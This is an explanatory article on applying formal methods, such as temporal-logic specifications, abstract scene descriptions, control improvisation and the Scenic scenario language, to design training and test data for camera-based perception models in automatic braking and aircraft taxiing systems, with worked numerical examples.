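# Using formal methods to design training and test datasets for machine-learning perception models

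## Why perception data needs to be designed

A perception model is a program that turns sensor data, such as a camera image, into a label, a set of detected objects or a measurement. To build one, engineers gather a training set of examples, attach the right answer to each, and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs mostly agree with those answers. They keep a second collection, the test set, out of training and use it to estimate how the model will do on new inputs. The choice of examples therefore determines much of what the model can do and how well engineers can judge it. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that states mathematically what a system should do and checks whether it does, offer ways to make that choice deliberately.

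One example is the simple emergency braking system described in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017). A camera takes pictures of the road ahead, a neural network looks for obstacles in them, and a controller sets the brakes from the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle. Braking changes the car's position, which changes the next picture, so the parts form a closed loop. Carmakers now fit such systems to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But preliminary tests of 2025 models showed trouble at high speed and in low light, so NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, proposed moving large carmakers' deadline for a stricter standard to September 2031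 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, November 2026).

### System, environment and specification

Formal verification takes three inputs, given here in the notation of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017): a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E), and the specification (Φ), which is the property the system should have. A verifier determines whether S satisfies Φ when it runs in E. It outputs yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample, which is a concrete run in which Φ fails.

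For the braking system, S comprises the camera, network, controller and brakes, and E comprises the road, the weather and whatever is ahead. Φ could be the requirement that the car always stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle. In signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time, this is in essence

G (distance between car and obstacle > 5),

where G stands for "at every moment". A counterexample would be one simulated drive, with a particular starting speed, light and obstacle position, in which the gap shrinks to 5 metres or less.

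The strength of a positive verification result depends on the method that produced it. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, require every formal method to be sound, meaning that whatever the tool establishes is true of the program's actual executions. Model checking, which explores every state of a finite model, is sound only with respect to that model, so someone must build a model that is faithful to the real system and small enough to explore. A variant that needs less computation examines only runs of a fixed length, so it can find errors but cannot show that there are none.

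Seshia and colleagues use the term more loosely. They include simulation and testing, even when the search for failures relies on best-effort heuristics, as long as a formal specification defines what counts as a failure. Most work on perception data fits this looser definition because there are too many possible images to check them all. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels holds 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has about 4.3 million digits. Dreossi and colleagues accept that no one can expect to prove a system with such inputs correct. They search until they find a counterexample or run out of resources, and in the second case the system could still be incorrect.

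### Why "pedestrian" resists definition

The distance rule is easy to write because it concerns the whole car. A rule for the network alone would have to specify which of all possible images contain a pedestrian, and nobody has a definition that does this. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives an example using dictionary definitions. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but "person" is defined in terms of "human", and each new term needs its own definition. Any non-mathematical definition has this weakness, which matters more when the concept (a human) is far removed from the data (an array of pixels).

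*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes the same gap in terms of logic. A formal language needs names for things and predicates that are true or false of them, and pixel arrays supply neither. A rule that every pedestrian has a head would require defining "head" in terms of pixels, which is no easier than defining "pedestrian" that way.

The US braking standard in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations) tests pedestrian performance with a mannequin that must meet a written specification. This makes the test repeatable, but it covers only mannequins built to that specification, rather than the full range of pedestrians.

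People can die when a perception system's concept of a pedestrian is too narrow. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to investigators, the radar registered her about 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software first classed her as a vehicle and then changed its classification several times. The investigators also found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

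Seshia and colleagues propose to avoid the difficulty by specifying the behaviour of the whole system exactly and the network only approximately. This is enough to judge a drive, but it does not give a learning algorithm the correct output for a particular image, so engineers still need labels.

### Labelled data as the specification

According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), designers want a component that detects all and only the elements that matter to the car's control decisions. No one knows how to write this requirement in a rigorous language, so the labelled training data serves as an implicit specification. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* concludes that, for certification, a dataset that is part of the specification must meet the same requirements as any other specification, including correctness, completeness and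 consistency.

This seems to match practitioners' experience. One engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said the team had requirements, but that they were "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification". Another described a chain of requirements running from the sensors through the data to the precision of the labels, and said a slight fault anywhere in it can cause "complete degradation of the entire system".

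A logical specification defines the correct behaviour on every input, whereas a labelled dataset defines it only on a finite list of inputs, and the learning algorithm generalises to the rest. If the dataset contains no one in a wheelchair, the model will still produce some output for a wheelchair user, and a test set with the same gap will not reveal whether that output is right. A model trained on biased data can also learn a correlation that holds only in that dataset. In a well-known case, a classifier meant to separate wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the background.

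Track tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) show how a narrow set of test cases can hide failures. In its standard test, the pedestrian dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests in which researchers varied the clothes and the lighting and drove three 2023 models at the dummy at 25 mph. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, as road workers do, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all under any lighting. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's regular night-time test. IIHS does not know why the two systems failed, and the tests did not examine the makers' training data, so the results show the limits of narrow testing but can't be attributed to narrow training.

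### How engineers score a detector

A classifier gives one label to a whole image. An object detector also locates each object by drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around it. To decide whether a predicted box is right, engineers compute its intersection over union with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the score is 0.6. If the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the score drops to 2,000/6,000, or about 0.33. With a common threshold of 0.5, the first box counts as a detection and the second does not.

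Precision and recall summarise the results of a test. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that have a matching box. If a test set contains 100 pedestrians and the detector draws 90 boxes, 80 of them correct, precision is 80/90, or 89%, and recall is 80/100, or 80%. The 10 false alarms lower precision, and the 20 missed pedestrians lower recall.

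Both figures depend on what is in the test set. Suppose that 90 of the 100 pedestrians appear by day and 10 by night, and that the detector finds 78 of the daytime pedestrians and 2 of the nighttime ones. Recall is then 87% by day and 20% by night. The same detector's recall would have been 87% on a test set with only daytime images and about 53% on one split evenly between day and night.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets such numbers as requirements for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. Its designers identified two hazards, missed pedestrians and "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for no reason and the driver has no chance to counteract it. Among other things, they required the network to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, to raise false positives within 80 metres in no more than 0.1%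 of images and, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, to miss a pedestrian in at most one frame.

They found that the scores take some getting used to. Two of the boxes they discuss scored 0.3 and 0.4, below the 0.5 threshold, although each lay on a real pedestrian. The true box in the first case was itself doubtful, probably because a single visible pixel below the arm had stretched it. If either pedestrian had been on a collision course, braking would have been the right response, so a detection can count as an error by the network's own measure without causing the car to fail.

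### The dataset-design problem

If data serves as a specification, it seems reasonable to construct it as carefully as one. Seshia and colleagues, in a paper that first appeared in 2016, ask whether formal methods can generate training and test data systematically. Engineers already use formal methods to generate tests for circuits and to find security holes in ordinary software. These tests raise confidence in a system but don't prove it correct.

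Perception data is harder to generate than test inputs for chips. Each input has to be a legal scene, without a car halfway inside a wall, for example, and it has to resemble what a real sensor would record. One bizarre input that exposes a bug can be enough for a chip designer, but a learning algorithm trains on the whole dataset, and the mix of examples affects what it learns. The dataset's designer therefore needs to control the distribution of examples, because otherwise there is no guarantee that the algorithm will converge on the right concept. The dataset must also be large and varied enough for the model to generalise. Engineers can use generated data for retraining as well as testing, by training the model on the cases that exposed a fault. To meet all these requirements, Seshia and colleagues suggest control improvisation, a theory of random generators that obey formal constraints.

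Borg and colleagues built SMIRK's dataset by hand, with the same aim on a modest scale. They first wrote requirements for the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For instance, the images had to include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and no labelled box could exceed the smallest possible one by more than 10% in any dimension. They then scripted scenes in which a pedestrian crosses from the left at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, which makes 280 scenarios. Crossings from the right add 280 more, and walks along the road add 56. Repeating these with eight pedestrian figures gives 4,928 scenarios.

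All of these scenes are legal, and anyone can check what they include. Their realism and distribution are weaker. Every pedestrian moves in a straight line at constant speed, and the script contains as many crossings at a 4 m/s run as at a 1 m/s stroll, which doesn't match how people cross roads. The simulator's catalogue also limited the scenes, since its only children are boys and its only road workers are men. Writing the requirements down made these gaps easy to find, though it did not remove them.

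### Random collection and pixel attacks

Driving around and recording, the obvious alternative to designing a dataset, does not guarantee a representative sample. In theory, a simple random sample contains every kind of scene in its true proportion, even the rarest. But *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* notes that truly random collection is hard to achieve, and that no one can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. Image distributions are also hard to compare, because the comparison requires meaningful variables and raw pixels are not meaningful. Random sampling works better in confined settings than on an open road. Mammograms, for example, all show the same part of the body under calibrated conditions, and they vary mostly with known factors such as age.

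If a certain combination of clothing and light appears in one scene out of 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 scenes has about a 90% chance of containing no example. A designer can deliberately include that combination. Combinations matter because factors interact. In the IIHS tests, the Mazda slowed more for a reflective jacket (53%) than for black clothes (30%) on an unlit road, but less for the jacket (62%) than for black clothes (84%) under the brightest lighting. Designed data does not contain scenes in the same proportions as the road, so a model's failure rate on that data is not its failure rate in traffic.

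Another way to get difficult inputs is to alter an image's pixels. An adversarial example is an ordinary image x plus a small change δ, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the model F give a different answer, so that F(x + δ) ≠ F(x). Attack algorithms search for the smallest such δ. These attacks matter for security, but in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) would give priority to changes that could arise naturally in the model's intended use. A designer makes such changes in a description of the scene, which has a few meaningful variables instead of 1.8 million pixel values, and a simulator generates an image from it. Because the simulator places every object, it can also supply the correct label.

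In one experiment, researchers varied a car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness, and recorded which images the classifier Inception-v3 got wrong. One misclassified image showed a car too far away to be a hazard. Another showed a car slightly on the wrong side of the road, close enough that the error could break the safe-distance requirement.

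## Describing scenes by a few meaningful features

The Inception-v3 experiment described each image with only three numbers. Most methods for designing perception data rely on a similarly short description. This keeps the problem small enough to handle but limits which failures they can find, because a search over three variables cannot detect a failure that depends on a fourth.

### From descriptions to images

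The concrete feature space contains every raw input a perception model can take. For a colour camera, these are all possible arrays of pixel values. The abstract feature space has far fewer variables, each meaningful to a person, such as the time of day, the weather or the position of a car. Some papers call it a semantic feature space or a modification space. A generator is a function that turns a point in the abstract space into a concrete input. It can be a 3D simulator, a program that pastes cut-out cars onto a background, or a neural network.

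Dreossi and colleagues write X for the set of all images, A for the abstract space and γ: A → X for the generator. In their braking example, A is the unit cube [0, 1]³. The image γ(0, 0, 0) is dark, with the car on the left and close to the camera, and γ(1, 1, 1) is bright, with the car on the right and far away. They also define an abstraction function α, which maps an image to its description in A. α cannot be defined on all of X, because a picture of a kitchen has no "distance to the car", so they restrict it to images of one car on one desert road.

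Engineers can build a large feature space by combining smaller ones. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced a software toolkit that lets a user describe a car by two numbers for its position and one for its heading. The user can then combine several cars in an array, so ten cars take 30 numbers. The user can also write a scenario program, which defines both the legal scenes and their probabilities. Some variables may describe the system under test, such as its cruising speed.

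The abstract space of scene descriptions is far smaller than the concrete space of images, which has 256^1,800,000 points for colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. They described each scene by six variables: two for the plane's position and one each for its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. With six cloud types and ten values for every other variable, there are 600,000 descriptions. The researchers simulated 30 seconds of taxiing per test, so testing every description would take about 208 days of simulated time. That is too long for most purposes, but engineers can learn something about a space of this size from a few thousand samples.

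The generator can also label its images with almost no extra work. When it places a car of a chosen size at a chosen spot, it can calculate the bounding box instead of having someone draw it. For the taxiing network, the labels are the plane's offset from the centreline and its angle to it, and both follow directly from the description. Labels produced this way can still be poor. For example, the doubtful box in SMIRK's test was in a simulated image.

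### Fourteen variables for a road scene

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, built a generator for pictures of roads with one, two or three cars. Fourteen numbers determine each picture:

| Feature | Variables | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 | one of 35 road scenes |
| Car models | 3 | one of 36 models for each car |
| Car positions | 6 | sideways position and distance of each car |
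| Image settings | 4 | brightness, sharpness, contrast, colour |

The generator pastes pictures of cars onto a picture of a road. For each road, a person draws a trapezoid around the area where cars may stand and sets the size of a car at the trapezoid's near and far edges. The program then calculates a car's size at any position in between and checks that every car is visible. This small amount of manual setup prevents most absurd pictures, such as a car in the sky or a distant car as large as a near one.

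To measure how much two pictures differ, the researchers compare their descriptions m and m′:

d(m, m′) = (how many of the first 4 variables differ) + √[(m₅ − m′₅)² + … + (m₁₄ − m′₁₄)²]

The first four variables, which are the background and the car models, have no natural order, so the formula only counts how many of them differ. The other ten are quantities, for which the formula uses Euclidean distance.

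In one of the paper's examples, two pictures have the same background and car models and differ only in two position coordinates, which are (0.50, 0.41) in one picture and (0.20, 0.80) in the other. The distance between them is √(0.30² + 0.39²) = √0.2421, or about 0.49. The paper gives 0.48, a difference that rounding of the coordinates could explain. A third picture has the same positions as the first but a different background and one different car model, so its distance from the first is exactly 2.

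This measure is crude. Any change of background adds 1, whether the new road runs through another desert or a forest. If positions run from 0 to 1, as they seem to, moving a car across its whole range counts as much as swapping a family car for a sports car. This hardly matters for picking a varied set of pictures, which is what the researchers used the measure for, but a small distance does not guarantee that the model will treat two pictures alike. In the three-variable braking example, Dreossi and colleagues found a single point where Inception-v3 failed in the middle of a cluster of correct answers.

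### When findings carry over

A failure at one point of the abstract space shows only that the model failed on one generated image. To conclude that the model fails in scenes of that kind, an engineer has to make three assumptions, each of which could be false: that the description includes every feature that matters, that each feature can change without changing the others, and that the generated image matches the description.

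In the track tests, the Mazda slowed for a dummy in black clothes but not for one with reflective strips. A description that lists only the car's speed, the lighting and the pedestrian's path would be the same for both runs, despite their opposite outcomes. A simulator in which every pedestrian wears black would show only the car slowing.

Dreossi and colleagues require α to be injective, which means that no two images share a description. They can do this because they consider only one car on one road. In broader settings, any description short enough to be useful will match many images, and an engineer can at best hope that the model gives the same answer on all or nearly all of them.

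Another way to deal with a missing feature is to let it vary without naming it. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, studied a network that estimates the distance to a lane marking. They described each scene by the vehicle's distance and angle. In one experiment, they cut a gap of random width into the marking and deliberately left it out of the description. They then trained an image generator with an extra noise variable, and it learned to use that variable to represent the gap. Each pair of distance and angle therefore produces many images, one for each value of the noise. The method suits variation that engineers "either do not know how to, or do not wish to, define". But the noise variable has no stated meaning, so if a failure depends on it, someone has to look at the image to discover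 that the marking was broken.

Some failures arise from two variables together. In an experiment with the VerifAI toolkit, Dreossi and colleagues had a simulated car steer around a disabled car and some traffic cones. They varied the positions and orientations of all the objects, the colour of the disabled car, and the cruising speed and reaction time of the car under test. When the disabled car behind the cones was orange, the neural network failed to detect the cones, so the test car began its lane change too late and hit the disabled car. The scene description has no variable for the contrast between a cone and its background, which depends on both the disabled car's colour and its position relative to the cones. A test of orange cars parked elsewhere would therefore probably have missed the failure.

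Real scenes also produce such combinations. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) cite a fatal crash in which the camera of a partly self-driving car failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, and they point out that a human test designer would be unlikely to think of that combination. In the Boeing system, the plane's own shadow, which appeared only at certain times of day and in certain weather, caused the network to fail. Searching an abstract space can therefore lead to causes that nobody listed, provided that the space includes the features that combine to produce them and the search varies those features together. But the search reports only the values at which the model failed, so a person still has to work out that a shadow was the cause.

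Entangled features also lead engineers to blame the wrong variable. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, compared two generators that draw small coloured shapes. In the first, the style setting changes only the style. In the second, the "rough" style also makes the object about 30% larger, and the "sketchy" style makes it about 21% smaller. For each feature, Sarkar computed an F statistic, which divides the variation in the model's error between groups of images with different settings by the variation within those groups. A high F suggests that the feature affects the model's error. With the second generator, F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, and F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. Someone who saw only the second generator's figures would conclude that the model is sensitive to style, when much of the effect comes from size.

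Sarkar suggests using such shifts to detect bad generators. This worked in the experiment because a clean version of the same generator was available for comparison, which is rare in practice. Without one, a high F for style could equally mean that the model really depends on style. Measuring the objects in the images at each style setting would be more direct.

A generator can also fail to draw what the description states. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the flight simulator X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25%, so they used only values of 25% or more for rainy scenes. If they had tested lower settings without checking the images, they would have recorded results for light rain from images that showed no rain. A neural network may also respond differently to rendered rain than to real rain, a concern that applies to rendered images in general.

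### Simulators, formulas and learned generators

Hand-built simulators come closest to meeting these conditions. Programmers define the variables, so their meaning is clear and most of them can change independently. The labels are exact. However, these simulators offer a limited range of content, so one with 35 backgrounds cannot reveal failures that occur only with other backgrounds.

*CAMUS* goes further and makes the simulator part of the specification. Nobody can define "pedestrian" for all possible images, but a simulator does contain a definition, however simplistic, namely whatever pixels it draws when the description includes a pedestrian. Girard-Satabin and colleagues therefore replace a requirement on all images with one on all descriptions. If S is the set of descriptions, g the simulator and f the model, the requirement becomes

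for every s in S, Φ(s, f(g(s))) holds.

The property Φ can refer to pedestrians because s lists them and their positions.

One simple requirement for a perception component p is that it should recover the description s from the image g(s), so that p(g(s)) = s for every s. Since small errors are often harmless, the requirement can be relaxed to allow a tolerance ε, so that ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε. Engineers can also drop variables that do not matter, such as decoration.

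Even the relaxed version can be impossible to satisfy. If two descriptions produce the same image, p must give the same answer for both, so the requirement can hold only if the descriptions are within 2ε of each other. For example, if every X-Plane rain setting from 0% to 25% gives the same image, no network can guarantee an error below 12.5 percentage points. A pedestrian completely hidden behind a van raises the same problem, and a larger tolerance is not acceptable there, so the requirement has to be limited to what the camera can see.

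A proof of such a requirement would cover every image the simulator can produce, which no amount of testing can do, but it would not cover any other images. *CAMUS* is also a long way from practical use. Its only experiment uses tiny black-and-white images in which a Python script places one-pixel obstacles, and the network must raise an alarm if any obstacle is in the bottom half. The abstract reports a successful proof, but the paper defers the experimental results to a later version. It also leaves to future work the translation of a realistic simulator into logic, which could involve millions of variables.

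Learned generators learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Serrano and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 simulated images of 16 by 16 pixels, each paired with its distance and angle. The images it reproduced scored 0.823 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Learned generators have the advantage of being neural networks, so a proof tool can analyse them together with the perception model.

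Generators trained only to produce convincing images usually start from random numbers without assigned meanings, and researchers look for the meanings afterwards. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) sets a strict standard, under which each number should control a single visual attribute and no other number should affect that attribute. Controls found by earlier methods typically affect several attributes at once, partly because of the training data. According to *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), each combination of features has to be as frequent among the random inputs as among the training images, and with typical datasets this prevents the features from separating fully. If the training photographs show snow only by day, for instance, a control for snow is likely to brighten the picture as well. Both papers find that attributes are better separated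 in the generator's internal layers, which are free of this constraint.

Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, let an engineer request almost anything that can be named in ordinary language, but the engineer can't be sure what else will change. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that standard diffusion models, when asked for a darker-skinned woman with red hair and a sad expression, often produce a darker-skinned man with black hair instead. *SafeFix* starts from real training images to keep unrelated details the same, then uses a second model to check whether each result has the requested attributes and still fits its original label. It discards the images that fail. The reliability of the labels therefore depends on the second model's output, whereas a simulator can calculate labels directly.

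### Who chooses the features

Domain experts usually choose the features. They can start from standards such as ISO 34503, which arranges the operating conditions of automated vehicles in a tree of road types, weather and other conditions. Experiments can then shorten the list. Fremont and colleagues at first included the position and appearance of a tyre mark on the runway, but removed the mark when tests showed that its effect was negligible. That was reasonable for the network they were testing, although a retrained one might react differently.

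A feature that nobody lists is still present in the images. If the generator holds it at a fixed value, the tests will miss any failure that depends on it. If it varies but nobody records it, the failures it causes will look random. Statistical analysis does not help with the fixed features, and Sarkar acknowledges that such an audit covers only what the generator exposes.

Researchers also automate some of this work with vision-language models, which take images and text together. These models can, for example, extract features from existing photographs to give a recorded dataset an abstract description. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, extended part of the ISO list to 232 concepts, from road markings to types of precipitation, and collected ten images of each. GPT-4o identified the main concept in 40% of the images when given the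 whole list at once. It identified 73% when they divided the list among five prompts, each written for a different kind of expert and with explicit reasoning steps. At that rate, a dataset's description would still lack more than a quarter of the conditions it should contain. They consider 73% good enough for offline work, such as choosing scenes to simulate, but not for a car that has to detect on its own when it has left its operating conditions. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better.

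Finding features that are missing from the list is harder. Xu and colleagues have one model propose attributes and another assign their values to each image, then look for values that are both rare and error-prone. In *SeFaR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) begin with an expert's list that has deliberate gaps. A car's colour, for example, might be "black, green, blue or _", where the blank stands for anything the expert did not think of. They take 100 images on which a driving network meets a requirement, such as not accelerating when a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. A diffusion model edits one feature in each image, ten times. Whenever the network breaks the requirement on an edited image, a vision-language model compares that image with the original and lists the differences. The most frequent differences become features for the next round.

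This procedure added teal to the list of colours that cause failures. Green, which was already on the list, had the largest effect, and the network broke the requirement in 39.7% of tests when the vehicle ahead became green. The procedure also found background features that the expert had not listed. When the requirement was not to steer left from the leftmost lane, changes in lighting led to failures in 29.1% of tests, changes to traffic-light poles in 26.7%, and both together in 51.3%. Combining features did not always increase the failure rate, which was lower for green trucks (25.5%) than for green vehicles in general.

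Some of these failures may be spurious, because an edit can remove the condition that makes the requirement apply, for example by moving the car out of the leftmost lane. In automatic checks, 93.4% of the edited images kept the condition. The researchers think the true figure is higher, because they looked at some of the rejected images and found them acceptable.

The list of features was still incomplete. When the diffusion model was free to change the whole background, the network passed only 9.7% of the tests of the left-lane requirement, whereas it passed most of the tests that changed a single background feature. Mozumder and colleagues attribute this to several features changing at once. Features that neither the expert nor the vision-language model has named may also be partly responsible.

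## Stating which scenes are legal and how likely each is

A complete list of features, with a range for each, can still allow scenes that make no sense. If the cloud type and the amount of rain vary independently, rain sometimes falls from a clear sky. If cars can stand anywhere, some stand inside a wall. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of 12 cars in random positions on a road, where some face sideways or backwards and others overlap. If a car looks plausible only when it points within 5 degrees of the direction of traffic, one random heading in 36 is plausible, and 12 random headings are all plausible about once in 4.7 billion billion tries.

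The designer has to state a distribution over scenes as well as constraints. Constraints can exclude absurd scenes, but a dataset that satisfies them could still consist of a thousand pictures of the same empty road at noon.

### Control improvisation

Seshia and colleagues suggested using control improvisation for this task. The theory began with programs that improvise on jazz melodies, which should follow the harmony, stay recognisably close to the original and not play the same thing every time. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017) turned these three requirements into a general mathematical problem in *Control Improvisation*.

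The outputs are words, meaning finite strings of symbols, with a minimum and a maximum length. I is the set of words that satisfy a hard specification, and A is the subset of I that also satisfies a soft one. The task is to find a random generator whose distribution D meets three conditions:

- Hard constraint: Pr[w ∈ I] = 1
- Soft constraint: Pr[w ∈ A] ≥ 1 − ε
- Randomness: λ ≤ D(w) ≤ ρ for every w in I

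Every output must be legal, and at least a fraction 1 − ε of outputs must also satisfy the soft specification. The upper bound ρ on each output's probability prevents any one output from occurring too often. A lower bound λ above zero ensures that every legal output can occur, which matters for testing.

The paper's example uses strings of three binary digits with no two 1s in a row. The digits could represent three parking spaces, where a 1 is a lorry so wide that the spaces beside it must stay empty. The five legal strings are 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. Suppose 001 is a recorded scene and the soft specification accepts strings that differ from it in at most one digit. Then A contains 000, 001 and 101.

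If every output must be in A (ε = 0) and none may have a probability above 1/4, the problem has no solution, because the three strings in A can add up to at most 3/4. With ε = 1/4, the generator can solve it by giving each string in A a probability of 1/4 and each of the other two 1/8. If the designer also wants every legal string to have a probability of at least 1/5, the problem again has no solution, because all five would need exactly 1/5 and the strings in A would make up 60% of the output instead of the required 75%.

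In general, a solution exists exactly when

1/ρ ≤ |I| ≤ 1/λ,  |A| ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ  and  |I| − |A| ≤ ε/λ,

where |I| and |A| are the sizes of the sets, and division by λ = 0 gives infinity. The generator can always take the simple form used above: toss a biased coin to choose between A and the rest of I, then pick uniformly from that set.

Most of the computation therefore consists of computing the sizes of the sets and sampling from them. Both take polynomial time when the constraints are defined by deterministic finite automata, which are machines that read a string from left to right with a fixed amount of memory and only one possible next step. If an automaton can have several possible next steps, one string may correspond to many paths, so counting paths no longer counts strings. The problem is then #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known polynomial-time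 algorithm. It is also #P-hard for context-free grammars in general, though there is a polynomial-time method when one constraint is an unambiguous grammar and the other a deterministic automaton. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018) adds an adversary that makes some of the moves, as another driver might. Even deciding whether a solution exists is then often PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as the same class of counting problems.

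Road scenes do not fit this theory neatly, because positions are real numbers. Two scenes that differ by a millimetre count as different outputs, so a generator could satisfy the bound ρ and still produce many near-copies. Fremont and colleagues mention a minimum distance between outputs as another possible requirement, but leave it out to keep the theory general. A designer can instead write the whole distribution over scenes as a program.

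### A scenario program, line by line

Scenic is a programming language for this purpose. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, together with requirements that the scenes must meet. The following program describes a road with a carelessly parked car:

```
1   param map = localPath('Town04.xodr')
2   model scenic.simulators.carla.model
3   param weather = Discrete({'ClearNoon': 3, 'HardRainNoon': 1})
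4   ego = new Car
5   spot = new OrientedPoint on visible ego.laneGroup.curb
6   parked = new Car left of spot by Range(0.2, 0.6),
7       facing Range(-10, 10) deg relative to roadDirection
8   lead = new Car ahead of ego by Range(5, 30)
9   require ego can see parked
10  require[0.8] (distance from ego to parked) < 20
```

Line 1 loads the map of a town. Line 2 selects CARLA, a driving simulator, and a library that defines cars and roads for it. Line 3 makes clear weather three times as likely as heavy rain. Both are simulator presets that set cloud and rain together, so this program cannot produce rain from a clear sky.

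Line 4 creates `ego`, Scenic's name for the car that carries the camera. The line gives no further details, so by default Scenic places the car at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic there.

Line 5 picks a random visible point on the kerb beside the car's lanes. This point has a direction as well as a position. Lines 6 and 7 put a parked car to the left of it, 20 to 60 centimetres from the kerb and up to 10 degrees askew. The position of the car's centre depends on its width, which depends on the model of car, so the program must choose the model, look up its width and then calculate the position. Scenic works out this order itself, whereas in an ordinary language the programmer would have to write out the steps. Line 8 adds another car 5 to 30 metres ahead of the camera car.

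Line 9 is a hard requirement that the parked car be in view in every scene. Scenic adds some hard requirements automatically, for example that objects must not overlap. Line 10 is a soft requirement that the parked car be less than 20 metres away in at least 80% of scenes, which corresponds to ε = 0.2 in control improvisation. The distributions in lines 3 to 8 replace the bounds λ and ρ with a more detailed description of the randomness.

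To apply line 10, the sampler enforces the condition with probability 0.8 and otherwise ignores it. An 80% minimum is guaranteed only if the sampler makes this choice once for each finished scene and keeps it through any failed attempts. Suppose that 10% of scenes would meet the condition anyway. With one choice per scene, the share rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82%. With a new choice at every attempt, it would be only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 36%, because attempts that ignore the condition succeed more often.

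*Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version of the language, which described only still scenes. The later version can also give objects behaviours, such as a car following its lane and braking whenever something comes within 5 metres. A program can then require a condition to hold throughout a simulation or at some moment in it. Another command adds random noise to the positions and headings in a single concrete scene, which produces variations on a known failure. Researchers have used Scenic programs to retrain a car detector and to test and retrain the Boeing taxiing network.

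### Rejection sampling and pruning

To produce a scene, Scenic runs the program with random values and checks the requirements. If any requirement fails, it discards the attempt and starts again. This method, called rejection sampling, produces exactly the distribution that the program defines. But if a fraction p of attempts succeeds, each scene takes 1/p attempts on average. Ten independent requirements that each hold half the time would take an average of 1,024 attempts per scene. If the requirements contradict each other, the sampler never finishes.

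Programmers can avoid many rejections by building a condition into the way they place an object. Line 7, for example, draws the heading from the permitted 20-degree range. A program that drew any heading and then required it to fall in that range would define the same distribution but discard 17 attempts out of 18.

Scenic also prunes the sample space by removing values that cannot lead to a legal scene before it draws any. Suppose a road is 7 metres wide and a car's centre is at least 0.9 metres from the edge of its body. A car centred within 0.9 metres of the roadside would stick out, so the sampler can ignore a strip of that width along each side, which together make up about a quarter of the road. Requirements that relate two cars also allow pruning. If a car needs an oncoming car within 30 metres, for example, the sampler can drop every stretch of road with no oncoming lane within that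 distance. Time limits help as well, since a car that travels at no more than 15 metres per second and has to reach a junction within 10 seconds must start within 150 metres of it.

This pruning removes only attempts that would have failed, so it does not change the distribution. In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, it could reduce the number of attempts by a factor of three or more. All the reasonable scenarios they tried took at most several hundred attempts per scene, or a few seconds. Sampling moving scenes can take much more computation, because some violations appear only during the simulation, and the sampler must then discard the whole run.

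### Leaving parameters open

`Range(5, 30)` in line 8 makes Scenic draw a distance at random. With `VerifaiRange(5, 30)` instead, the external VerifAI toolkit chooses the distance. It can run a simulation, measure how close the system came to violating its specification and use the result to choose the next value. One such method starts from a given distribution and gradually shifts it towards values that cause failures. The share of failures among the resulting scenes is not a failure rate in traffic, as with other designed data.

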